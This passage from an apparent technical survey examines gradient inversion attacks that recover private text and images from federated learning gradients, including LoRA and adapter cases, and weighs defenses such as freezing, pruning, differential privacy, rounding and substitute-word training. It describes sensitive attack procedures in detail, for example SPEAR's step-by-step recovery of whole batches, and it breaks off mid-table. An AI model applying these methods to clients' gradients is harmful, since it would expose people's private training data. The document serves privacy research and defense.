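The comparison with BERT isn't perfect, because its test sentences had far fewer tokens than a photograph has patches. Longer sentences shouldn't affect the span test much, though, as long as they stay well below 768 tokens.

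Vision transformers can still leak photographs if they meet the conditions for APRIL's formula. Lu and colleagues could see almost no difference between the original images and those the formula calculated, but with several images in a batch, it returned a single unrecognizable mixture.

#### A small but important part of the gradient

Image attacks depend heavily on the gradient of the position table. When Lu and colleagues left it out, gradient matching failed to recover the real image and instead produced what they called "twin data", meaningless patterns whose gradients are almost the same as the real image's.

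The researchers checked whether twin data appeared simply because leaving out the position gradient gave the attack less to work with. In their model for handwritten digits, the position table accounts for only 6,528 of 7,123,210 gradient entries, or less than 0.1%. Leaving out about 590,000 entries from one of the model's blocks instead didn't produce twin data. The position gradient therefore seems to matter because of its content, since each row shows how one place in the image affected the loss. For text, the vocabulary already rules out meaningless inputs.

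*Breaking the Privacy Promise* found the same weakness in vision transformers when clients train only small added matrices and leave most of the model unchanged. Its attack limits the search to images that a generator can produce, an idea the paper credits to text attacks that limit the search to a vocabulary. With the generator alone, many reconstructions still had distorted or misplaced patches, much as a text attack can recover the right words in the wrong order.

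The attack's results improved greatly when the server added trainable position vectors to the model's later blocks. The table shows the scores for single images. The attack without these vectors is GIAS, an earlier method that also uses a generator.

| Images | PSNR without extra positions | PSNR with extra positions | SSIM without | SSIM with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 25.9 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
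| Faces | 11.7 | 19.5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Cars | 9.0 | 20.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

For faces, the typical pixel error fell from about 26% to 11%. The attack relied on the extra position vectors and on a generator trained on pictures similar to the clients'.

The improvement became small with batches of 16 or 32 images. It was also smaller when each client trained on 16 images over two to eight local steps. The best average PSNR of any attack was then about 14, an error of about 20%. DAGER's attack on GPT-2, by contrast, still recovered nearly all the text of 16 sentences after 80 local steps. But the image clients shared a much smaller part of the gradient, so the difference between images and text isn't the only cause of the gap.

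### Exact recovery of images

Some image models leak whole batches exactly. Text attacks separate the gradient G = ZᵀD into its two factors by relying on the vocabulary, which limits the possible rows of Z. *SPEAR* uses a limit on D instead, so it needs no prior knowledge of the images.

The attack works on a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU. If this is the first layer, each image enters the model as one long vector. When the ReLU sets an output to zero, a small change in that output doesn't affect the loss, so the error signal is exactly zero. In an untrained model, this happens for about half of outputs.

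For example, suppose two images have input vectors a and b, and the layer has six outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error signal of a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Error signal of b | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Column of the gradient | 2a | b | a + 2b | −2b | −a | 3a + b |
| Bias gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 4 |

The observer sees only the numbers in the last two rows, not the formulas with a and b. Columns 1 and 5 lie on one line through the origin, columns 2 and 4 lie on another, and each of the other two columns lies on a line of its own. The observer can conclude that each shared line belongs to a single image. Dividing column 1 by its bias gradient gives 2a / 2 = a, and dividing column 2 by its bias gradient gives b.

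With more images, lines become flat surfaces of higher dimension. For a batch of B images, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. It picks B − 1 columns of the gradient at random and finds the flat surface that contains them.
2. It counts how many of the other columns lie in the same surface. If one image has an error signal of zero in all the chosen columns, the surface belongs to the other images and contains about half of all columns. Otherwise it contains very few.
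3. It measures how far each column lies from a surface that passes this test. These distances, with their signs, are the missing image's error signals, up to a common factor.
4. It repeats this until it has the error signals of all B images, uses the bias gradient to find the common factors, and solves for the images.
5. It checks that the recovered images would make the ReLU switch off the right outputs.

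The chance that a random choice of columns works is roughly B/2^(B−1), or about 1 in 26,000 for 20 images, so each additional image nearly doubles the work. For 16 images, *SPEAR* calculates that the attack needs about 180,000 random choices on average, which a graphics processor can test quickly.

On networks with 200 outputs per layer, the attack exactly recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 photographs, even at 720 by 720 pixels, and took less than three minutes per batch. With 24 small images per batch, the success rate fell to 63% because many searches reached the limit of two billion choices. Networks with 2,000 outputs per layer leaked every batch of 24.

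In a small trial, the researchers used gradient matching to get a rough version of each image and predict which outputs were zero. This replaced most of the random guessing. The combined attack recovered 6 of 10 batches of 100 images exactly and found more than 97 of the 100 directions in the others.

SPEAR++ removes most of the guessing in another way. It starts with a random surface, rather than randomly drawn columns, and tilts the surface to reduce its total distance from all the columns. The tilting tends to stop at surfaces that contain many columns. The tests used 100 batches of small CIFAR-10 images in each setting.

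| Outputs per layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A batch of 150 such images has 460,800 pixel values, far more data than any of the text batches that DAGER recovered. So text is not always more exposed than images. A fully connected layer treats a whole image as one input vector, so even a large image uses only one direction in the gradient, while a sentence in a transformer uses one for nearly every token.

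Most modern image models don't begin with such a layer. *SPEAR* also tested VGG16, a convolutional network with fully connected layers at the end. From batches of 16 photographs, the attack recovered the inputs to the first fully connected layer almost perfectly. But these inputs were features computed by the convolutions, and turning them back into pictures gave only approximate results. Vision transformers usually replace ReLU with a smoother function that isn't zero for all negative inputs, so the attack doesn't apply to them directly either.

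### Comparing text and images directly

*MMGIA* comes close to a direct comparison, because Zheng and colleagues attack clients that train on image-text pairs. Their method reconstructs the image and the text by gradient matching, then uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, to move the two reconstructions towards the same meaning.

On single photo-caption pairs from Flickr, matching alone gave an SSIM of 0.28 for the photos and a ROUGE-1 of 0.55 for the captions. The combined method raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.86. The captions seem to have leaked more, but Zheng and colleagues note that image and text metrics aren't directly comparable.

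The models also differed, with ResNet-50 processing the photographs and the large version of BERT processing the captions. Both reconstructions relied on gradient matching, so the experiment doesn't measure the main advantage of text attacks, which is that they can test tokens exactly. Some captions were also unusually easy to guess. CIFAR-100 has no captions, so the researchers inserted each image's category into a fixed sentence.

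A fairer test would use transformers of the same shape, with as many image patches as text tokens, and give the attacker the best available method for each type of data. It would also use a common measure of harm, such as how often someone could identify the person in the reconstructed photograph or text.

Such a measure might favor images in some cases. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports that its reconstructed faces revealed who the people were, despite a typical pixel error of about 11%. A phone number with one digit in ten wrong is useless, but a medical note with a tenth of its words missing usually still reveals the illness.

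Mistakes are also easier to see in images. Bouros and Liavas think an attacker can usually spot poor reconstructions easily by looking at them. But a wrong word in a fluent sentence doesn't look wrong, as FILM's false dates and amounts showed. An image generator can cause the same problem by adding realistic details that were never in the original.

Encoders are the clearest case in which text may not be more exposed than images. On BERT, the DAGER attack returned mostly scrambled text for batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Lu and colleagues report that their reconstructions from a vision transformer, also an encoder, stayed recognizable when they increased the batch from 4 to 24 photographs, though they judged this by eye and recovered the labels beforehand. Still, an observer could learn less from eight scrambled sentences than from 24 blurred but recognizable pictures.

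## When embeddings are frozen or only small adapters are trained

Developers who fine-tune a large model often freeze most of its weights, which saves memory, computing time and network traffic. A client sends no gradient for a frozen weight, so the observer loses whatever that gradient would have revealed, as *Breaking the Privacy Promise* notes for adapted vision transformers. Freezing the embedding table stops its gradient from revealing which words are in the input, but hardly affects the attacks on attention layers. Training only small adapters also limits those attacks, to a degree that depends mainly on the adapter's rank.

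### Freezing the embedding table

If the client freezes the embedding table, there are no gradient rows to read, so FILM has no word list to start from. The observer also can't estimate word counts from row sizes or check a recovered sentence against the rows. In a model with tied embeddings, freezing the table also removes the output layer's gradient.

Gupta and colleagues suggest freezing the embedding table as a defense against FILM. A pre-trained table already holds useful vectors, so freezing it during fine-tuning probably does the model little harm. Freezing would probably hurt a model trained from scratch much more, because its table would stay random. Meerza and colleagues treat freezing as standard practice in federated fine-tuning.

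The attacks on attention layers still work when the embedding table is frozen, because the first attention layer receives the same vectors either way. *DAGER* never uses the table's gradient, and Kalikman and colleagues assume that the observer sees every gradient except the embedding layer's, so both sets of results apply unchanged.

Freezing the embedding table can even help the observer when the client takes several local steps, because the same text then produces the same first-layer inputs at every step.

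A client could also freeze the first few blocks. The first trained layer would then receive vectors that already depend on context, so the observer couldn't test tokens one at a time. In a decoder, the observer could still run possible sentence beginnings through the frozen blocks and test the results, but would have no first-layer list to narrow the candidates. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, this would take roughly 30 million tests instead of 200,000. In an encoder, the observer would have to use gradient matching instead, which Li, Xu and Dras found to work well on BERT's middle blocks.

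### The gradients of a LoRA adapter

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is one of the most widely used ways to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + AB

A is a d by r matrix and B is r by d, where r is the adapter's rank. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a rank of 16, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

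For input vectors Z, the layer's output is ZW₀ + ZAB. The outer-product rule applies to A and B separately, because each is a linear layer. B receives the inputs ZA and has the layer's error signals D. A receives the inputs Z, and its error signals are DBᵀ, because backpropagation has to pass through B first. The two gradients are

G_B = (ZA)ᵀD = AᵀG

G_A = ZᵀDBᵀ = GBᵀ

where G = ZᵀD is the gradient that the client would have sent if it had trained the whole matrix. Both adapter gradients are therefore the full gradient multiplied by a narrow matrix that the observer knows. Many versions of LoRA also multiply AB by a constant, which rescales the gradients but doesn't change what they span.

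### The first training step

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter doesn't change the model at first. While B is zero, G_A is also zero, so the observer learns nothing from G_A.

B does get a gradient. Each column of that gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors Aᵀz, which are the input vectors reduced from d numbers to r. The observer knows A, so they can calculate Aᵀz for every token in the vocabulary and run the span test on these reduced vectors. The test can work if T is below r. With 10 tokens and a rank of 16, a random unit vector is typically √(1 − 10/16) = 0.61 from the span, far above the usual threshold. Once T reaches r, the reduced vectors normally span the whole r-dimensional space, so every token passes.

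After B has moved away from zero, the columns of G_A are weighted sums of the full input vectors. They span all of those vectors if DBᵀ has rank T, which is possible only if T is no larger than r. (*DAGER* requires T to be below r, but the test on A also works when they are equal, because r is smaller than d.)

A single step may not be enough. After one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, B equals −ηAᵀG, and its rank can't exceed the number of tokens in that step. If the first batch had 10 tokens, the next gradient of A has at most 10 independent directions, even if the adapter's rank is 256. That would be too few for a different text with 30 tokens.

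### When the text has more tokens than the adapter's rank

If there is too much text, every token passes the span test on the gradient of a fully trained matrix, while the true tokens fail it on the gradient of A.

The earlier example with "cat" and "sat" shows why. Their input vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the full gradient has the columns (2, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose the client trains an adapter of rank 1 whose B is (0.1, 0, 0.1). The gradient of A is then a single column equal to 0.1 times the first column plus 0.1 times the third, which is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The vectors of both true words are 0.82 away from the line through this column, so both words fail. A word with the vector (1, 1, 1) would pass, although it isn't in the text.

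With a rank of 2, B has a second row. If that row is (0, 0.1, 0), the gradient of A gains the column (0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The two columns span the same plane as the full gradient, and both true words pass again.

Suppose a sentence has 40 different tokens, the hidden size is 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16. The gradient of B is useless for the span test because 40 shortened vectors fill a 16-dimensional space. The gradient of A has 16 columns, which cover only part of the 40-dimensional span of the true vectors. If the directions were random, the distance from the columns' span would typically be √(1 − 16/40) = 0.77 for a true token's unit vector and √(1 − 16/4,096) = 0.998 for an unrelated token's, so a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would reject the true tokens as well as the unrelated ones.

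But true tokens are still closer on average, so an observer could rank the vocabulary by distance instead of accepting or rejecting each token. The gap would be less clear in practice, because real token vectors share many directions and some tokens contribute far more to the gradient than others.

The observer may also have gradients from more than one adapter. Adapters on the query, key and value matrices of the same layer receive the same Z, so three adapters of rank 16 provide up to 48 columns, which could be enough for 40 tokens, while two provide at most 32. Several rounds of training on the same text could also help, because B changes between rounds and each gradient of A then mixes the input vectors differently. If B changes only slightly, though, the additional directions are weak and easily lost to rounding.

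The gradient of A alone has 65,536 entries, more than enough to encode 40 tokens, so the difficulty lies in separating them.

### DAGER on a LoRA adapter

*DAGER* tests its attack on LoRA with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers trained adapters of rank 256 on Rotten Tomatoes sentences in batches of four, and ran the attack after three passes over the data so that B was no longer close to zero. It reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.95 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.94. Each batch had about 74 words, well below the limit of 256.

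Papers disagree on whether that rank is typical. *DAGER* calls it standard for Llama 2 and cites a study of LoRA by Biderman and colleagues. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, cite the original LoRA paper for a typical range of 1 to 64 and conclude that real training often fails to meet DAGER's condition. The same four sentences would exceed the limit for a single adapter at rank 64, and one sentence of average length would exceed it at rank 16.

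The experiment therefore shows that LoRA doesn't protect short texts when the rank is high, but it provides little evidence about the lower ranks that many developers use. The same limit should apply to TIGER, which tries to extract T directions from each layer's gradient.

### FedSpy-LLM with small adapters

An attack that compares whole gradients can continue above the adapter's rank. Meerza and colleagues designed FedSpy-LLM partly for this case. They add a third term to its loss:

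loss = mismatch between the gradients + γ × distance from the span + μ × (length of the part in the null space)²

They define the null space as the d − r directions outside the span of the gradient's columns. They argue that if the search could move freely in those directions, too many different texts would fit the gradient.

By this definition, however, the new term is the square of the distance that the attack already penalizes. Squaring penalizes large deviations more heavily but adds no information about the text. When T exceeds r, the true input vectors lie partly outside the span, so both penalties push the search away from the correct answer, and gradient matching has to counteract them.

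Meerza and colleagues tested two methods made for federated learning. SLoRA is a version of LoRA that begins with ordinary training to find a better starting point. FedAdapter uses bottleneck adapters, which are small networks added to a frozen model:

output = h + f(hW_down)W_up

W_down shrinks a vector h from d numbers to m, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the result back to d numbers. The gradient of W_down has only m columns, so m limits the span test as r does in LoRA. The experiments used r = 32 and m = 32, with four texts per batch. Each cell shows ROUGE-1 for DAGER, then for FedSpy-LLM.

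| Model and dataset | Whole model trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.50 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, CoLA | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.46 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| BERT, clinical notes | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
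| GPT-2, clinical notes | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.54 |

Adapters lowered every score, but FedSpy-LLM and DAGER still recovered a substantial share of the words. FedSpy-LLM did better than DAGER in every adapter test, although the difference was negligible on GPT-2 with FedAdapter and CoLA. On CoLA, adapters reduced recovery of word order more than recovery of the words. With SLoRA, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-2 fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.36 and 0.42 on all three models.

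DAGER's scores on the longer texts are surprisingly high. Each clinical note had up to 256 tokens, so a batch could contain more than 1,000, about 32 times the rank. The span test should then reject nearly all the true tokens, yet DAGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.54 on GPT-2 with SLoRA. Meerza and colleagues attacked a randomly chosen training step, which may sometimes have fallen in SLoRA's initial phase of ordinary training. That could explain the SLoRA score, but it wouldn't explain the scores with FedAdapter.

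FedSpy-LLM also lost oddly similar shares of its whole-model ROUGE-1 on short and long texts. It kept 75–80% with SLoRA and about 60% with FedAdapter on both Rotten Tomatoes and the much longer clinical notes. If rank were the main obstacle, scores should have fallen much more on the longer texts. The comparison also includes scores for FILM and APRIL with both kinds of adapter, although those attacks rely on gradients of tables that the client would have frozen. The experiments suggest that small adapters still leak text, but they are weak evidence for how the leak depends on rank.

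### Adapters placed directly after the embedding table

Bottleneck adapters usually sit inside or between the model's blocks, where each vector already depends on context. Some designs also place an adapter directly after the embedding table. Each vector entering that adapter depends only on its own token, so the observer can again test each word in the vocabulary, even though the table is frozen.

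Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, use this for their Unordered-word-bag-based Text Reconstruction attack (UTR). The server is honest but curious, and the attack has two stages:

1. The observer divides each column of the W_down gradient by its bias gradient, as in the attack by Bouros and Liavas, and tests which tokens' vectors lie in the span of the results. This gives an unordered list of words.
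2. The observer builds sentences from the list, discarding candidates that repeat a word immediately or fail checks of grammar and meaning. They run the remaining candidates through the model up to the next adapter, and test whether the resulting vectors lie in the span of that adapter's gradient.

Chen and colleagues prove that the first stage can identify at most m different tokens. In their main experiments, m is half the hidden size, which is 384 for BERT, 640 for GPT-2 Large and 1,792 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These adapters are far wider than the m = 32 adapters in the FedSpy-LLM tests. The attack recovered less with narrower adapters.

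They also compared the number of tokens in the text with the number recovered through the adapter after the embedding table. In 1,280 trials on CoLA, with batches of 1 to 256 sentences, the number recovered leveled off slightly below m.

For batches of up to eight sentences, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were at least 0.99 on all three models and datasets. On Qwen2.5, both scores were 1.00 even for 128 sentences. On GPT-2 Large, the attack recovered 128 CoLA sentences perfectly, but its scores on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes dropped from nearly perfect at 32 sentences to zero at 64.

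Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's causal mask made longer texts harder to recover. But Qwen2.5 has a causal mask too, so the narrower adapter is a likelier cause. The adapter's width doesn't explain everything, though, because the 128 CoLA sentences have about 830 words in total, more than the roughly 540 in the 64 SST-2 sentences. Repeated words are unlikely to explain the rest, because they take up less room only in the first stage.

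The choice of tolerance may partly explain this. With a strict tolerance, the attack worked on small batches but failed on large ones, while a looser tolerance kept it close to perfect. This would be expected if the true vectors in large batches lay slightly outside the span.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks is unreliable. Their scores for LAMP, and for DAGER on BERT, are identical to the scores in *DAGER* for models whose clients trained all the weights, so they don't measure how well those attacks work on adapters. Chen and colleagues also say that DAGER's code wasn't public, although *DAGER* links to it.

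UTR's success depends on where the adapter sits and how wide it is. Chen and colleagues note that the attack doesn't apply directly to other fine-tuning methods, and standard LoRA has no adapter after the embedding table.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can overcome the rank limit by changing both the pre-trained model and the adapter weights before sending them to the client. Sami and colleagues used this attack to recover text and images from LoRA gradients with high fidelity, without requiring the number of tokens to stay below the rank. Sami also led a 2025 study of an attack that recovered fine-tuning data from bottleneck adapters, again using an altered model.

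This assumes a much stronger attacker than an honest-but-curious observer, and the changes can make the model perform worse. Sami and colleagues argue that clients may still not notice, because they often download a model without verifying it, and phones usually train in the background while charging. A hospital or company that fine-tunes a well-known public model could detect changes to the frozen weights by getting the originals from an independent source and comparing them with what the server sent. This check wouldn't cover the adapter weights, which have no public original and change in every round.

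## What noise, pruning, rounding and masking do to each channel

Freezing withholds some gradients entirely. A client can also send every gradient but first delete entries, add random noise or store fewer digits. These changes affect each channel differently, because recovering the word list from the embedding rows requires only telling zero from non-zero, while the span test requires an exact relationship among all the entries of a column.

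### Pruning

In gradient pruning, the client sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero and sends the rest. This has little effect on the embedding channel, because each of GPT-2's embedding rows has 768 entries and a token stays on the observer's list if even one entry in its row remains nonzero. Gupta and colleagues tested pruning on FILM's word-list stage with batches of 16 Wikipedia sentences.

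| Entries deleted | Perplexity of the trained model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 11.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 12.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% | 15.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 99.99% | 19.21 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With 99.99% of the entries deleted, the observer still found 90% of the tokens, although pruning at that level raised the model's perplexity by two thirds. GPT-2's embedding table has 38.6 million entries, so deleting 99.99% would still leave about 3,900, or several for each token in the batch.

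If the model has tied embeddings, pruning might even help the observer, because the output layer fills the rows of unused tokens with tiny numbers, which pruning deletes first. In the output layer, the words the model gave the lowest probability have the largest signals, so pruning mostly hides words that the model predicted well.

The span test should be far more fragile. In the earlier example with "cat" and "sat", the gradient's columns were (2, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), which all lie in one plane. Setting the last entry of the first column to zero changes that column to (2, 1, 0). The three columns then span the whole space, so every word in the vocabulary passes the test.

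Published experiments don't show this fragility. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, deleted 99% of the gradient entries at random and report that DAGER recovered text as well as before. On Enron emails, its ROUGE-1 stayed at 1.00 for GPT-2 and 0.96 for Llama 2. This is hard to reconcile with the outer-product rule, unless the pruning missed the matrices that the attack used. *AEGIS* (2026), a defense paper discussed below, reports that deleting half the entries lowered DAGER's ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 to between 0.55 and 0.81. But its version of DAGER also uses the embedding rows, so part of that score may come from a channel that pruning barely affects.

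### Noise and the word list

Noise leaves no row at zero, so the observer has to judge which rows contain more than noise. In DP-SGD, the client clips each example's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit C, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to C. The formal guarantee depends on clipping because it limits how much any one example can change the result. Under this guarantee, removing one example from the data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small probability of failure. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3.3 million for ε = 15, so the guarantee is very weak at ε = 15.

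The guarantee applies to each example rather than to each word. If a word occurs in many sentences, each one adds to its gradient row, so the row can stand out from the noise even when no single sentence's contribution would. Noise therefore tends to hide rare words first, and these are also the most revealing.

Gupta and colleagues ran FILM's word-list stage against DP-SGD in the same setting as before.

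| ε | Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 11.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 11.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 12.86 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 14.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DP-SGD with ε = 1 hid every token and did less damage to the model than deleting 99.99% of the gradient. Freezing the embedding table did much less damage, raising perplexity only from 11.40 to 11.48, but it blocks only the word-embedding channel.

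The precision figures don't fit the test that Gupta and colleagues describe. Their observer accepts a token if the largest absolute value in its row exceeds σ√(2 ln d). For d = 768 this threshold is 3.65σ, roughly the largest value to expect in a single row of pure noise. But the observer tests 50,257 rows. Each noise entry has a probability of about 0.00027 of exceeding the threshold, so a row of 768 entries has an 18.5% chance of passing, and about 9,000 unused tokens should pass. The batch has 16 sentences of fewer than 40 tokens each, so it contains at most 624 different tokens. Precision should therefore be at most about 6%, even if the observer finds every true token.

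The reported figures imply far fewer false entries. With ε = 15, for example, a recall of 0.49 means the observer recovered at most 306 true tokens, so a precision of 0.97 implies about nine false ones. The rows for ε = 5 and ε = 10 also imply no more than about 15 false entries. A threshold near 5.2σ would produce similar numbers. Perhaps the experiment used a higher threshold than the paper gives, the noise in the gradient was weaker than the σ in the formula, or the observer tested only part of the vocabulary.

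More can leak than the recall figures show. If a token's signal is spread evenly over its row, an observer who sums the squares of all 768 entries can detect a signal about a third as strong as the weakest one detectable from the largest entry alone.

### Why slight noise breaks the span test

If noise changes the last entry of the third column in the earlier "cat" and "sat" gradient from 1 to 1.001, the smallest singular value rises from zero to 0.0006. That is far above DAGER's cutoffs of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, so the observer keeps all three directions and every word passes.

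An observer who knows that the text has two tokens can keep only the two strongest directions, but then the test rejects the true words. The noise has slightly tilted the plane that these directions span, so "cat" is now 0.00005 away from it and "sat" 0.00025, both above the threshold of 10⁻⁵. The wrong words "dog", "ran" and "mat" are still about 0.71 away. The gap between true and wrong words is almost unchanged, and the test fails only because its threshold is so close to zero.

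The same happens in a real matrix. Noise with standard deviation σ in every entry of a d by d matrix produces singular values of up to about 2σ√d. For d = 768 and σ = 10⁻⁵, that is again about 0.0006. True directions with singular values below this can't be distinguished from the noise, and the stronger ones tilt.

TIGER doesn't need a threshold, because it searches for the vectors with the smallest total distance over the first 15 layers. If the noise is independent across layers, summing the distances makes the gap between right and wrong vectors 15 times as large but the random variation only about four times as large. TIGER also doesn't have to infer how many directions to keep, because it takes the number of tokens as known.

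Kalikman and colleagues compared the two attacks on Gemma 3, with sequences of 16 tokens. With any of the noise levels in the table, DAGER's ROUGE-1 was zero for every batch size. These are TIGER's scores:

| Sequences | No noise | σ = 10⁻⁵ | σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | σ = 10⁻⁴ | σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
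| 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The number of sequences matters more than the amount of text. With σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, TIGER reached 0.91 on one sequence of 128 tokens, but 0.40 on eight sequences of 16 tokens, which also total 128. Each sequence adds a first token that the attack must find without earlier tokens to build on. The lowest scores in the table may partly reflect chance matches of common words.

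The attack fails at much lower noise levels on encoders. On EmbeddingGemma, noise of 10⁻⁵ cut TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 0.91 to 0.48 for one sequence and from 0.81 to 0.20 for four. LAMP scored 0.16 on the same four sequences.

### What the noise test shows about differential privacy

Kalikman and colleagues call their noise "DP-style". They add Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to each entry, but they describe no clipping step, state no ε, and leave clipping strategies to future work. Without clipping, nothing limits the influence of one example, so σ alone doesn't determine ε.

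Such noise can be far too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. By a rough calculation, if a client clipped the gradient of one sequence to a length of 1 and added noise with σ = 10⁻³, a single training step would have an ε of about 500,000. The experiment therefore shows that small amounts of noise don't protect text, but not that TIGER works against DP-SGD with an ε of 1 or 10.

The researchers also tested the attacks only with noise up to σ = 10⁻³. To choose this range, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on a set of multiple-choice questions at different noise levels, and accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 10⁻². On that task, at least, a client could apparently add ten times as much noise with little loss of accuracy.

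Real DP-SGD also requires the client to compute and clip each example's gradient separately. In *AEGIS*, a simple implementation made each training step take 2.3 to 7.5 times as long and used 35–49% more memory. Optimized software may be faster.

### Rounding to 16 bits

Many clients train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which rounding can change an entry by up to 0.4%. The usual 32-bit format has a rounding error about 65,000 times smaller.

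Rounding doesn't change the word list from the embedding rows, because rows of zeros stay zero. It also hardly affects counts from the output bias. The gradient of −2.9998 in the earlier example becomes −3, which still corresponds to three occurrences.

For the span test, rounding acts like noise. With four sequences, BF16 lowered TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 0.99 to 0.95 on the decoder and from 0.72 to 0.66 on the encoder, while DAGER's fell to zero. But *AEGIS* reports DAGER scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in BF16. *AEGIS* converted the gradients to 32 bits before the attack, but that can't restore lost digits. It also adjusted DAGER's thresholds for each family of models, whereas Kalikman and colleagues kept the original first-layer threshold of 10⁻⁵. Rounding may therefore defeat DAGER only at that threshold.

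Papers also disagree about how well DAGER works under noise. With σ = 0.001 on the same Llama model, *AEGIS* reports a ROUGE-1 of 0.51 on Wikipedia text and 0.05 on movie reviews. Kalikman and colleagues found zero on Gemma 3 with a hundredth of that noise. *AEGIS* includes embedding rows in its version of DAGER, which could explain some of the difference. Feng and colleagues couldn't test this because DAGER's code produced an error when they added noise.

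### Building tokens from shared symbols

Some recent defenses try to remove the specific signal that an attack uses. Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Subword Embedding from Bytes Gains Privacy without Sacrificing Accuracy and Complexity*, replace the large embedding table with a code that gives each token a random sequence of eight symbols, each drawn from a set of 256. They call these symbols bytes. The model looks up the eight symbols' vectors, joins them and passes the result through a small feed-forward network to get the token's vector.

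The rows of the new table reveal which symbols occurred, but many tokens share each symbol. In Zhang and Xu's data, a single sentence had about 25 different tokens but more than 120 different symbols. They calculate that 120 symbols leave about 50,000 candidate tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary. FILM's sentence search ran out of memory with that many candidates, so they gave it only the true tokens plus 7,000 random ones, and it still recovered little.

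Their count includes every token that has at least one of the observed symbols. An observer who knows the code can keep only the tokens whose eight symbols were all observed. The server would presumably know the code, since it distributes the model. With 120 of the 256 symbols present, a random token passes this stricter test with probability (120/256)⁸, or 0.2%, which leaves about 117 wrong tokens out of GPT-2's 50,257. The defense works better for larger batches, because a few sentences are enough to use nearly all the symbols.

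The version that translated best leaks more. It represents each symbol by a row with a single 1 and joins eight such rows, so the row rule applies to the first layer of the small network, whose gradient reveals which symbols occurred in each of the eight places. Practically no wrong token would match in all eight places with 25 different tokens, but about 2,600 would with 300.

The span test should also still work, because the vector entering the first attention layer depends only on the token and perhaps its position. Zhang and Xu explicitly excluded gradient matching and tested only FILM, without adapting it to the code.

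The defense didn't reduce accuracy. On a German-to-English translation task, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 34.5 to 35.4, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 30.8 to 30.6. These were small models trained from scratch, though. The code can't simply be added to an existing pre-trained model, and Zhang and Xu haven't tested it with fine-tuning.

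### Training on substitute words

GHOST, a defense Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, changes the text instead of the gradient. For each token, the client takes the 70 tokens with the most similar embeddings and discards those that seem to mean the same thing, such as other forms of the same word. From the rest, it picks the substitutes that change the model's internal vectors least, then trains on the resulting text.

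All the channels then work as before, but they reveal the substitute text. DAGER's ROUGE-1 against the original Enron emails fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on GPT-2 and from 0.96 to 0.02 on Llama 2.

ROUGE probably overstates the protection, because it counts only exact matches. In the paper's example, "ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Almost no word matches, but a reader could still guess that something about a dispute had ended. Feng and colleagues also used METEOR, a score that recognizes synonyms, and had people judge how similar the meanings were. They left out scores based on embeddings because GHOST is designed to keep the embeddings close.

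The cost to the model is considerable:

| Model and task | Original text | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
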